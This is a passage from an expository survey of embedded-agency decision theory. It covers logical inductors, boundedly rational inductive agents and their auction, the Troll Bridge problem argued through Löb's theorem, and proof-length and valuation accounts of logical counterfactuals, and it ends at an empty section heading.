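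He derives from this what he calls the law of logical causality. If learning about an event would change the probability that an agent gives to its own action, even though the agent already knows its policy, then the agent must treat the event as an effect of its action. A perfect predictor's choice to fill the box is such an event, so the agent should reason as if one-boxing put the money there. The prediction of a fallible predictor that knows no more than the agent is not an effect in this sense, because it tells the agent nothing new.

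Both LICDT and LIEDT appear to follow this law, which accounts for LICDT's mistake in XOR Blackmail. Once the letter has arrived, an agent that learned there was a disaster could infer that it will refuse, so the law counts the disaster as an effect of refusing. But the agent's choice doesn't affect whether there is a disaster, so the law is too broad as a guide to what depends on an action. It describes what these agents learn from exploration better than what they ought to believe.

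Demski defines a fair decision problem to say when LICDT and LIEDT agree. In a fair problem, each action's long-run expected utility depends only on how often the agent takes each action, and is the same whether the agent takes the action deliberately or while exploring. If expected utility also varies continuously with these frequencies, the problem has at least one equilibrium, a set of frequencies that is a best response to the expected utilities it produces. If either agent's action frequencies converge, they converge to an equilibrium.

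The agents can still differ. Suppose an agent's payoff rises with the probability its inductor gave to the action it takes. Always going left and always going right are then both equilibria. Which one an agent reaches depends on its inductor, and it may never settle at all. Demski conjectures that LICDT and LIEDT have the same possible end states when payoffs vary continuously and depend only on the action and the inductor's probabilities for each action. He could prove agreement only for the simplest problems, where each action has a different fixed payoff, such as the choice between $5 and $10.

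Fairness amounts to assuming that the agent can run a randomised trial on its own actions. This assumption fails when the environment reacts to the exploration itself, as in the Troll Bridge problem.

### What exploration costs

The most obvious problem with exploration is that some actions are disastrous. An agent that drives along a cliff road and explores on 1% of its decisions will soon steer off the road. If the agent makes many decisions, lowering the exploration rate ε only delays this. It also makes the agent learn more slowly about every harmless action.

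Exploration may also mislead the agent about an action, because taking an action at random can differ from choosing it. The agent may do a different amount of computation before acting, and others may find the action easier or harder to predict. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an imitator, for example, defecting at random benefits the agent if the opponent expects cooperation, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agent defected as a matter of policy. Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic ray example raises the same difficulty.

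Finally, a predictor that foresees exploration can respond to it. In transparent Newcomb, both boxes are open, and the predictor fills the large one only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. Suppose the agent uses the same 99% rule as before. If it saw a full box infinitely often, it would one-box every time, since it only sees a full box when it is about to one-box. The inductor would become more than 99% sure of this. But then the rule would make the agent two-box, so the predictor would have left the box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only finitely many times. After that, the large box is always empty, because the predictor foresees each time that the agent would explore if the box were full. Demski thinks other methods of exploration do only a little better.

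### Testing hypotheses by following their advice

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids these problems in part by assigning no reward to options the agent does not pick. The agent faces a series of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. In each problem, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will receive, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for each problem. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two requirements.

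- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- It covers every hypothesis in a given class, such as all efficiently computable ones. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to test it by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if these tests go badly enough. Specifically, the total reward from the tests minus the total promised must fall without limit.

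In the earlier choice between $5 and $10, suppose a BRIA kept taking the $5 and estimating a reward of 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1. This promise always exceeds the agent's estimate, so the agent has to test the hypothesis. Each test yields exactly the promised reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate has to be 1, and since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward has to approach 1 too. It can achieve that only by taking the $10 nearly every time.

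Garrabrant's rich trader has no counterpart here. A hypothesis that predicts no reward for taking the $10 can't stop the agent from taking it, because the agent considers only hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it already expects.

### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by running an auction for each decision. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and receives the reward. Its bid becomes the agent's estimate of that reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. With this allowance, the amount each hypothesis receives over time is unlimited, but the total for all hypotheses in a single round shrinks to zero.

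Suppose a hypothesis that recommends the $5 and promises 0.5 has been winning every round. Another hypothesis, with less wealth, recommends the $10 and promises 1. It saves its allowance until it can bid 0.51, wins, pays 0.51 and receives 1. Its wealth is now 1, so it can bid 1 in each later round and get 1 back. A hypothesis that recommends the $5 and promises 1 would lose half its bid whenever it bid 1, and would have to save up again before its next test. Tests that reduce the agent's reward therefore become rarer and rarer, whereas LIEDT and LICDT keep exploring at a constant rate.

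The promises are essential because an agent that followed whichever policy had earned the most when tried could choose the worse policy. Suppose each problem consists of numbers, and the agent receives the number it picks. One policy picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tries the first policy on the pair 0.2 and 0.4 and the second on the pair 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6. The promises correct for this because a hypothesis that promises the largest number and delivers it has a perfect record even when all the numbers are small.

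### What a BRIA learns

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA does at least as well, on average and in the limit, as any option with a payoff guarantee that an efficient program can identify. The same holds for options whose payoffs look random to the agent and have a known average. Suppose one option pays the value of a remote binary digit of π and the other pays a stated amount. If no efficient program can guess such digits better than chance, the agent learns to take the digit when the stated amount is below 1/2 and the stated amount when it is above 1/2. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. It generally can't run within the same limits as all of them, because some hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never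 test that promise.

The theory also handles a problem that a logically omniscient agent cannot. The agent chooses between a safe option, which always pays 1/2, and a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option on this problem and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice and the value of each option would always prefer the option it was not going to pick, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns to take the safe option because the second option has paid 0 every time the agent took it. The agent does not take into account what the second option would have paid at other times.

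Oesterheld and colleagues show that a BRIA learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem. The proof requires one-boxing to have a guaranteed payoff, which it does when the predictor is always right. In Demski's version, where the contents of the closed box depend on a price p, the same theorem implies two-boxing if the agent's hypotheses can read p, because two-boxing then guarantees 10p and the agent can match that average only by two-boxing almost always. The agents generally act as evidential decision theory recommends, and by the same reasoning they should pay in XOR Blackmail, where paying on receipt of the letter reliably loses 1 and refusing reliably loses 2. So the theory solves the problem of untaken actions, but its answers in these two cases are no better than those of LIEDT and LICDT.

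Two BRIAs playing a game against each other can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure alone. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each agent cares only about its reward in the current round. The theorem shows that pairs that do this exist, but it does not imply that a given pair will cooperate.

Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring agents to randomise and to minimise regret, the gap between what an agent earns and what it would have earned from the best option, because this can mean earning less. In one of their examples, an agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 is worth 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 is worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, since option 2 would have earned it 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns 1/4. The objection seems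 right to me, though a committed causal decision theorist would defend option 2. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration, but they don't want rationality to depend on a source of randomness that nobody can predict.

Some later work studies agents and their predictors without logical inductors or auctions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict themselves and one another with an idealised oracle. The oracle answers questions about a mixture of all programs that can themselves consult it. This makes the circularity explicit, but all the agents must start from the same prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that prepares for the worst case over a set of hypotheses, and one of the tests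 is Newcomb's problem.

### What the theory leaves aside

A BRIA's guarantees hold only in the limit, and they don't determine how it should treat any particular decision. Tests become rare but don't stop while some hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, so the agent can still run a fatal test of a disastrous action. The theory also doesn't require the agent's estimates to cohere as a logical inductor's probabilities do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether one could add such a requirement.

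The theory also covers only rewards in the current round. An agent with a long-term plan has to make sacrifices now for later rewards, and it is not obvious how an auction should divide the credit. A forum post that came out of discussions with Sam Eisenstat considers letting hypotheses buy the right to a future reward. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a fair coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for that reward on day 1. If the rules force it to sell to any higher bidder, a rival can wait for the toss, then offer slightly more than 10 after heads and nothing after tails. The sensible bidder then gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, so it bids too little and the agent may pass up its best action. If the rules don't force a sale, a bidder that happens to be rich early on can buy rewards far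 into the future and use the income to keep better bidders out.

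## The Troll Bridge problem

An agent that explores or follows the chicken rule sometimes takes an action for a reason unrelated to how good the action is. In the Troll Bridge problem, the environment reacts to that reason. Sam Eisenstat found the problem, and Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent can cross a river by a bridge or take a worse route. A troll under the bridge knows the agent's source code and blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

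| What the agent does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Crosses for a good reason | +10 |
| Stays off the bridge | 0 |
| Crosses for a bad reason | −10 |

What counts as a bad reason depends on the agent's design. If the agent acts on proofs, a bad reason is that its logic is inconsistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that crossing is worthwhile. If the agent explores, a bad reason is that its exploration rule has fired. The agent knows how the troll behaves. Agents of several designs become certain that the bridge would blow up if they crossed, even though their logic is consistent and it seems that they could just cross and collect 10.

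### Löb's theorem

The argument uses Löb's theorem, as did the spurious proofs in the choice between $5 and $10. The theorem states that if PA proves that a sentence φ is true if it is provable in PA, then PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem seems to permit circular reasoning, though it follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory like PA proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ", and suppose we add "not φ" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove φ. But PA fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. It must therefore be inconsistent, which means that "not φ" contradicts PA and so PA proves φ.

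### How a proof keeps the agent off the bridge

The agent in Demski's first version goes through the possible utilities from best to worst, starting with 10 and then 0. For each, it checks whether PA proves that crossing would yield that utility, and then whether PA proves that staying off would. It takes the first action for which there is such a proof, and stays off if there is none. This search order has the same effect as the chicken rule, as it did for the agents Benson-Tilsen analysed.

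Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The following reasoning takes place within PA.

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It crosses only when it has a proof in favour of crossing, so PA must also prove that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0. (This step uses the agent's respect for proofs. Once PA has proved B, only a conflicting proof can get the agent across.)
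3. PA has now proved two different utilities for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. By explosion, PA then proves that crossing yields 10. The agent looks for this proof first and crosses when it finds it. PA can verify all this, so PA proves that the agent crosses. (This step uses the chicken rule, since a proof that the agent won't cross makes it cross.)
5. PA has proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
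6. So, if PA proves B, then crossing yields −10. In other words, if PA proves B, then B.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

PA also proves that staying off yields 0, so the agent stays off the bridge.

In the write-up, Demski first assumes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general, because the same move would let PA prove its own inconsistency. Assuming first that PA proves B, as above, avoids the problem.

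Eisenstat's earlier write-up, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, gives a version of the problem without a troll. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. By a similar argument, PA proves that action 1 yields 0, so the agent takes action 2.

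Eisenstat's example was meant to refute Garrabrant's conjecture that A would hold if B did whenever "if B, then A" has a much shorter proof than "if B, then not A". In the example, PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" and has no proof of the opposite. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. The natural answer is that PA would still have been consistent and the agent would have received 10. The conjecture still fails if the agent searches only for proofs of at most n symbols. PA can then prove the opposite through a computation showing that the agent takes action 2, but that proof is longer than n symbols, while the length of the misleading proof grows only with the logarithm of n.

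### Whether the reasoning is faulty

An agent that acts only on proofs can reasonably stay off the bridge, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Some commenters find the reasoning sane. They argue that if the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. Another commenter thinks this is the right inference for an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge, but the wrong one for the agent while it is deciding. That seems correct, because crossing would be evidence that the logic is inconsistent, but the logic's consistency does not depend on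 whether the agent crosses. The same distinction between evidence and dependence separated the two versions of prg.

Eisenstat makes a similar diagnosis, calling the argument "causally backwards" because it goes from the agent's action to the proof search that caused it, and from there to the consistency of PA. In a causal model, supposing an action means cutting its links to its causes, so the supposition changes only the action's effects. Logic has no good counterpart to this operation.

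Demski compares the problem to Smoking Lesion, a standard case against evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistency in the agent's logic takes the place of the lesion, since it would cause both the crossing and the explosion. Agents that rely on proofs and those that rely on conditional probabilities share this weakness because both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it.

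Demski also offers an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would misplay the remaining moves, and that she should therefore not make the move. In reply to a commenter, Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be fair evidence of poor play to come. He still objects when the expected poor play is the only reason for thinking the move foolish, because the reasoning is then circular. An agent that acts only on proofs may have a separate reason to stay off the bridge, namely that it can't prove the bridge safe. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that uses probabilities, because it could take a calculated risk.

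### Agents with probabilities

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the bridge would hold if it crossed. Its expected utility from crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it should cross. Demski shows that a common kind of agent cannot reason this way, although one commenter expected any agent with sensible uncertainty about its own logic to do so.

This agent crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and stays off the bridge if it assigns probability zero to staying off. These two clauses are its chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays off if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first clause. This also covers the case where the agent's logic is inconsistent. An inconsistent logic refutes everything, so an agent that assigns probability zero to whatever its logic refutes would assign probability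 zero to crossing.

The argument carries over under four assumptions:

- The agent respects logic, which means that it gives probability 1 to whatever its theory proves and 0 to whatever its theory refutes. A proof of B therefore makes the probability of "the agent crosses and does not get −10" zero.
- It values crossing at the expected utility conditional on crossing. When the probability of crossing is positive, the division is defined, and zero divided by any positive number is zero. A proof of B therefore sets the value of crossing at exactly −10, however likely the agent thinks it is to cross.
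- Apart from a favourable comparison of utilities, only the chicken rule can make the agent cross, and the troll punishes that.
- The agent's theory can prove these facts about the agent.

Suppose the theory proves B, the statement that if the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge. The agent then values crossing at −10 and staying off at 0, so it can cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. B is therefore true if the theory proves it. The theory can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves B, and the agent is certain that crossing would be a disaster.

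The agent refuses to cross however small the loss from the explosion is. If the loss were 0.000001 instead of 10, crossing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of getting across safely exceeded about one in ten million, but the proof of B leaves no chance of a safe crossing.

Changing the agent's details doesn't help much. If the agent breaks ties by crossing, Demski adds ties to the troll's list of bad reasons, and the proof still works. He suggests a similar change for a proof-based agent that crosses by default, though he had not checked that version in detail. Demski's standard is that supporters of the decision theory in question should themselves agree that the punished reason is a bad one. Without that standard, one could object that a troll tailored to each agent proves little, since a sufficiently hostile environment can defeat any agent. Some defenders of proof-based decision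 theory don't agree that the reason is bad, because they hold that the agent really does control whether PA is consistent in this case and that its reasoning is therefore sound.

### Agents with logical inductors

The assumptions so far include logical omniscience, which a logical inductor lacks. Demski argued that the agent needs to respect only the proofs it can find, as long as it eventually finds this one. A commenter objected that if "provable" means provable in PA, the agent may cross because it has not yet seen the proof. If it instead means provable within the agent's limits, only finitely many sentences qualify, and Löb's theorem in its usual form does not apply. Demski replied that Andrew Critch has a version of the theorem for bounded proof searches, which needs some further assumptions.

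The exploring agent faces a troll that blows up the bridge on exploration rounds or if PA is inconsistent. If the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10 in a given round, it will cross in that round only if it is exploring or PA is inconsistent. The bridge blows up in both cases, so the proof's conclusion would be true, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

Demski claims that the argument also defeats LIEDT, the agent that uses a logical inductor to condition on its own actions. It may cross for a long time, collect 10 nearly every time, and seem to learn that the bridge is safe, but it stops crossing when it finds the proof. In the early rounds, the step from "provable" to "true" would presumably have failed, because the market would have reacted too slowly to a proof about that day's crossing to keep the agent off the bridge.

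The exploration that repaired the agent's conditional prices also makes it vulnerable here. Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that an inductor's beliefs come to agree with its theory in the limit, so on any given day the price of "the agent crosses and survives" may be slightly above zero. Exploring on 1% of days and then tossing a coin keeps the probability of crossing at about 0.005 or more in the long run, so it never becomes small enough for that error to matter. With an error of 0.0001, the agent expects a 2% chance of surviving if it crosses and a utility of −9.6, so it doesn't cross.

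The agent won't correct this mistake through experience. Once it stops crossing by choice, it crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. Its conditional prices are then accurate on every day that it crosses, and traders who think it could safely cross by choice never profit from that belief.

Demski omits the proof for logical inductors, so this case is less secure than the others. One test is a trader that starts with 90% of the money and trades to make the agent cross. If the market moves a sentence's price to 1 as soon as somebody proves it, a proof of B bankrupts that trader at once, and the argument probably works. If the price only approaches 1 quickly, the trader might stay solvent long enough to get the agent across, and the step from "provable" to "true" might fail.

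### A troll that only punishes exploration

A simpler agent shows how Troll Bridge differs from a problem that only punishes exploration. A typical reinforcement learning agent learns the value of each action from the rewards it receives and does not reason about proofs. If a troll blows up the bridge whenever this agent explores, the outcome depends on the agent's prior. The troll can stop it from ever learning to cross, because every exploratory crossing ends badly. But if the agent starts out believing that crossing is good, it crosses by choice, receives 10, and continues to cross.

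In Troll Bridge, an agent that respects logic and meets the other assumptions refuses to cross whatever its prior, even if it starts out very confident that PA is consistent. Its refusal therefore can't be explained as mere caution from thinking that PA is probably inconsistent.

The reinforcement learner fails just as certainly if the troll also punishes any crossing that isn't supported by a record of successful crossings. No agent can then make a first successful crossing, so none can build up the record. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that this version is no longer a criticism of the agent, because the agent could not have done better. In the original problem, by contrast, there is a strong intuition that the agent could cross and be fine.

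### Looser ties between belief and proof

Dropping the chicken rule would block the argument, but it would also bring back the spurious proofs the rule was meant to prevent, which are much more common than trolls. Most proposed solutions therefore interfere with the step from "the agent has a proof that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross by choice".

One approach limits how many shares a trader can move at a time, based on its record and budget. Traders can then no longer make enormous bets on a sentence once its proof appears, so even if B is proved, a richer trader whose bets favor crossing may still get the agent to cross. It is therefore no longer provable that a proof of B would keep the agent off the bridge, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove B. The proof never appears, and the agent crosses safely. However, the modified inductor is not a logical inductor in the strict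 sense, because some efficient traders can exploit the market by placing rapidly growing bets on settled sentences.

Demski finds it unprincipled to leave the link between prices and proofs loose. Tightening the link improves the agent's beliefs and removes an opportunity for riskless profit, but it makes the agent's decisions worse. No principle about belief recommends an exception for this one case. Making the agent disregard its own comparison once in a thousand decisions is no more principled. It also may not work, because the troll can treat a random lapse as a bad reason for crossing, just as it treats exploration.

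Another commenter suggests letting the agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks dangerous, or restore its earlier beliefs after finding the proof. Demski replies that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. Choosing a day for policy selection raised the same difficulty. An agent that restores its earlier beliefs will repeat the same reasoning unless it keeps some trace of what went wrong, and that trace may be enough to reconstruct the proof. Forgetting can also harm the agent. Suppose Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises this. An agent that works this out and then forgets it no longer knows how to earn the reward, and Omega still punishes it for choosing any other action.

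### Counterfactuals that need not follow proofs

Under Eisenstat's diagnosis, a possible fix is to forbid the agent to reason backwards from an action to its causes. One commenter proposed adding a causal order to logic and having the agent accept only proofs that an action causes a certain utility. This would remove the faulty step, but the commenter did not say how to determine the causal order of mathematical facts.

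A less demanding solution is to let the agent's counterfactual estimates, meaning its estimates of what would happen if it took an action, differ from its conditional expectations. Any method that evaluates an action by adding it to the agent's knowledge is likely to fail, because "crossing leads to disaster" and "the agent crosses" together imply disaster. Separate counterfactual estimates don't have to follow this inference, so the agent can fully respect logic in its beliefs and still cross.

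The first troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent. Suppose an agent facing it values crossing at 10 and staying off at 0, whatever anyone proves about crossing. This agent crosses, and PA can verify that it does. For this agent, B therefore amounts to "PA is inconsistent", which PA does not prove if its theorems are true. The agent gets 10, and its conditional expectation for crossing can also stay close to 10. That expectation would diverge from the fixed value of 10 only if somebody proved B, which never happens. Similarly, a proof-based agent with sound logic never has to carry out the threat in the chicken rule.

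A commenter objected that such an agent must be willing to act against conclusive proof, which might cause trouble elsewhere. Demski accepts that crossing requires this willingness. He argues that any solution has to break the link between proofs and expected consequences somewhere, and that here the break is only hypothetical. The troll could also treat a gap between the two estimates as a bad reason to cross. But it would then punish every agent that decides differently from a conditional agent, and since conditional agents don't cross either, no agent could do well.

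This solution permits too much. An agent with free counterfactual estimates may cross, but it may equally expect −10 from crossing and never cross. In the most permissive version, Demski requires only that if the agent takes an action, the results it expected actually follow. An agent that never crosses can't violate this requirement, however wrong it is about what crossing would lead to. Demski rejects that version as too weak and wants further constraints that bring the counterfactual estimates into line with the conditional ones as the agent learns, without forcing those estimates to follow every proof.

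## Inductors built to answer counterfactual questions

If an agent's counterfactual estimates may differ from its conditional expectations, something other than conditional prices has to determine them. One option is to change the inductor so that it directly produces an estimate for every action, including those the agent never takes.

### One belief state for each action

The smallest change is to tell the traders which action to consider. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen gives every trader a possible action as an extra input. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) The trader then bets on what will happen if the agent takes that action. For each action, the market computes a separate belief state, which is a probability distribution over bit strings that describe possible outcomes.

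On day n, the agent chooses as follows.

1. It reruns the calculation for every earlier day. For each of those days it recovers the action it took and keeps the belief state for that action. It discards the others.
2. For each action now available, it collects the bets that the traders make when given that action. A trader's budget depends on how its earlier bets turned out, counting only the bets it makes when its input is the action the agent really took.
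3. It finds prices at which those bets have almost no chance of a profit. Such prices exist because the bets vary continuously with the prices. These prices are the belief state for that action.
4. It averages its utility over the bit strings, using the probabilities in each belief state, and takes the action with the highest average.

Taken literally, step 1 makes the procedure call itself more than 500 million times by day 30, but storing the old results avoids this.

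This construction never divides by the probability of an action, so the agent has an estimate even for an action it is certain not to take. Each day's belief state for the action actually taken, put in sequence, forms a universal inductor that no efficient trader can exploit, even one that knows those actions. The agent's predictions about what it does therefore become as good as an inductor's usually are.

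The guarantee doesn't cover the other actions. In Garrabrant's choice between $5 and $10, the rich trader can still keep the agent taking the $5, because the record then contains only bets on the $5, and the trader prices those correctly.

This is presumably why Benson-Tilsen says the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals, and offers it only as a natural baseline. Bets on the $10 never enter the accounts here, which has the same effect as their lapsing under conditional contracts. The failure is also one-sided, because a trader that overrates an action gets the agent to take it and then loses money, while a trader that underrates an action may never be tested.

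Exploration would provide the missing tests, but the traders would learn what tends to accompany an action on the days when the agent takes it, which a conditional expectation already measures. In XOR Blackmail, for instance, traders given the action "pay" would learn that no disaster happens when the agent pays, so the agent would pay.

### Comparing the lengths of proofs

To correct a prediction about an action that never happens, the market needs some other way to settle the bet. One candidate is proof length. Garrabrant conjectured that a counterfactual holds when its proof is much shorter than the proof of its opposite. Participants at the workshop where he proposed this called it the "Trolljecture" because most of them felt it had to be false but none could find a good counterexample. They deliberately left "much shorter" undefined so that a single pair of sentences could refute the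 conjecture.

Eisenstat soon found such a pair, in the example where action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and the agent takes action 2, which pays 5. PA has a short proof that action 1 would have paid 0. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* allows that someone might be unsure what would have happened, but it is surprising for a notion of counterfactual to be certain of the less intuitive answer.

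A second example, which Benja Fallenstein had published earlier, does not rely on the consistency of arithmetic. Action 2 again yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA does not prove that the agent avoids it, and 0 if it does. If PA's theorems are true, no such proof exists, because the agent obeys the chicken rule, so the agent could get 10 by taking action 1. But PA proves that action 1 would yield 0, so the agent takes action 2.

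*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the idea by turning it into a number and by being more careful about premises. Take a set of premises, and let d(A) be the length of the shortest proof of A from them. The value of A is then

d(not A) / (d(A) + d(not A)).

If the premises prove A and don't prove "not A", the proof length for "not A" is infinite and A gets the value 1. If the premises contradict each other, they prove both, and the value depends on the relative lengths of the two proofs. If the proof of A takes 200 lines and the proof of "not A" takes 1,800, A gets the value 1,800/2,000, or 0.9.

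In Eisenstat's example, the premises are the axioms of PA, the claim that PA is consistent, and the claim that the agent takes action 1, which together are contradictory. A payoff of 10 can be derived in a few lines because it follows directly from the payoff rule. To derive any other payoff, one has to use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to show that the agent's proof search fails, conclude that the agent takes action 2, and then derive the payoff from the contradiction with the premise that it takes action 1. The natural answer, a payoff of 10, therefore gets a value close to 1.

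The repair didn't last. According to an update at the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to the revived conjecture as well.

The formula also cannot give any sentence a value very close to 0 or 1 when the premises lead to a contradiction in a few lines, because they then prove every sentence in only slightly more. This is reasonable for an obviously absurd supposition, but less so for naive set theory, whose axioms lead to Russell's paradox in a few lines, because mathematicians reasoned from those axioms for years, mostly coherently, before anyone noticed the paradox.

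One commenter still considers proof length the best candidate for an objective account of counterfactuals. The obvious alternative is to take the program that describes the world, replace the agent's code with a fixed action wherever it appears, and run the result. This works for exact copies of the agent but misses different programs that depend on the same mathematical facts, such as the second version of prg, which computes helper's digit itself. Accounting for such a program requires reasoning a short way back from the action to the facts it depends on. Eisenstat's example shows how this backward reasoning can go wrong, so the difficulty is allowing some of it but not all.

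### Values in a contradictory world

Alex Appel's proposal uses proof lengths to decide what bets pay. An imagined world is a finite list of sentences, W. The list may be contradictory, as long as propositional logic alone can't show this. A sentence should have a low value in that world if adding it to W produces a contradiction much sooner than W does by itself. Appel's first formula for the value of a sentence A is

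V(A) = (length of the shortest contradiction from W and A) / (length of the shortest contradiction from W).

Suppose W contains enough axioms for Ribet's and Wiles's proofs, together with the claim that Fermat's last theorem is false, and that its shortest contradiction has 10,000 lines. Adding "1 = 2" gives a contradiction in ten lines, so that sentence has a value of 0.001. Adding "every elliptic curve is modular" leaves only Ribet's part of the proof. If that takes 1,000 lines, the value is 0.1. The lengths are invented, but the values match what a number theorist would have thought in 1993, which is that if the theorem is false, a curve that is not modular is likely and 1 = 2 is not. The values also stay the same after Fermat's last theorem is proved, because the proof only supplies their denominator, 10,000. In a logical inductor, the same proof drives the price of the theorem's negation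 to zero, which leaves prices conditional on that negation without support.

However, the formula can't be the exact value. Many sentences have nothing to do with the contradiction in W, so neither the sentence nor its negation shortens the proof of the contradiction. Both then get the value 1, and their values add up to 2. A trader couldn't profit from swings in the price of such a sentence, so the price might never settle. Also, if W and A together are consistent, the formula divides infinity by infinity.

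Appel therefore treats the ratio as an upper bound. A valuation is any assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to sentences that meets five conditions.

1. **Proof length.** V(A) is at most the length of the shortest contradiction from W and A, divided by the length of the shortest contradiction from W and any sentence that follows from W by propositional logic.
2. **Equivalence.** Two sentences have the same value if propositional logic shows, given W, that they are equivalent.
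3. **Excluded middle.** V(A) + V(not A) = 1.
4. **Unitarity.** The conjunction of all the sentences in W has the value 1.
5. **Subadditivity.** V(A or B) is at most V(A) + V(B).

Under the third condition, an upper bound on a sentence's value gives a lower bound on the value of its negation. In the Fermat example, "every elliptic curve is modular" has a value of at most 0.1, so "some elliptic curve is not modular" has a value of at least 0.9.

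For this to work, the ceilings of a sentence and its negation must always add up to at least 1. Appel ensures this with a rule for counting lines. If W and A lead to a contradiction in L lines, and W and B lead to one in M lines, then W and "A or B" count as leading to one in at most L + M lines, by a proof that takes the two cases in turn. Since "A or not A" is a tautology, the lengths for A and its negation add up to at least the smallest length for any tautology, which is the denominator.

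A commenter worried that a contradictory W proves everything, including an outright contradiction, so the denominator would always be tiny. Appel answered that this doesn't happen because only sentences that follow by propositional logic alone count.

The reason for subadditivity is similar. One can refute "A or B" by refuting A and B separately, so its shortest refutation is no longer than their shortest refutations combined. But a shorter argument may refute both at once, so the value of "A or B" can be well below the sum of the values of A and B, even if A and B are mutually exclusive. In that case, ordinary probabilities would have to add up exactly.

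### Four events that no probabilities fit

Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and a valuation gives 1/2 to each event, each pair of events and each triple. This meets the third condition, since the complement of one event is a triple, the complement of a pair is a pair, and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. It meets the fifth, since any two of these values add up to 1. Suppose the proof lengths also allow this valuation.

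Suppose the market's prices form a probability distribution. Each event belongs to three of the four triples, so the prices of the triples add up to three times the total probability, or 3. Their values add up to 4 × 1/2, or 2. In Appel's market, a share is a bet against a sentence, and it pays the price minus the value. A trader that bets against all four triples therefore gains 3 − 2 = 1, whatever the distribution. So the market's prices can't be restricted to probability distributions.

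If the market prices each triple at 1/2, the trader's gain disappears. No other valuation can restore it, because the values of the four triples must add up to at least 2. Any two triples together include all four events, so by the fourth and fifth conditions their values add up to at least 1.

Traders cannot exploit these prices, but an agent that uses them to calculate expected payoffs can get impossible results. Suppose the four events are payoffs of $1, $2, $3 and $4, each priced at 1/2. Weighting each payoff by its price gives an expected payoff of $5, more than the $4 maximum. This problem does not arise with only two possible payoffs, because their prices add up to 1. With more than two, the agent would need a different rule for computing an expectation.

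### A market that no bet can beat

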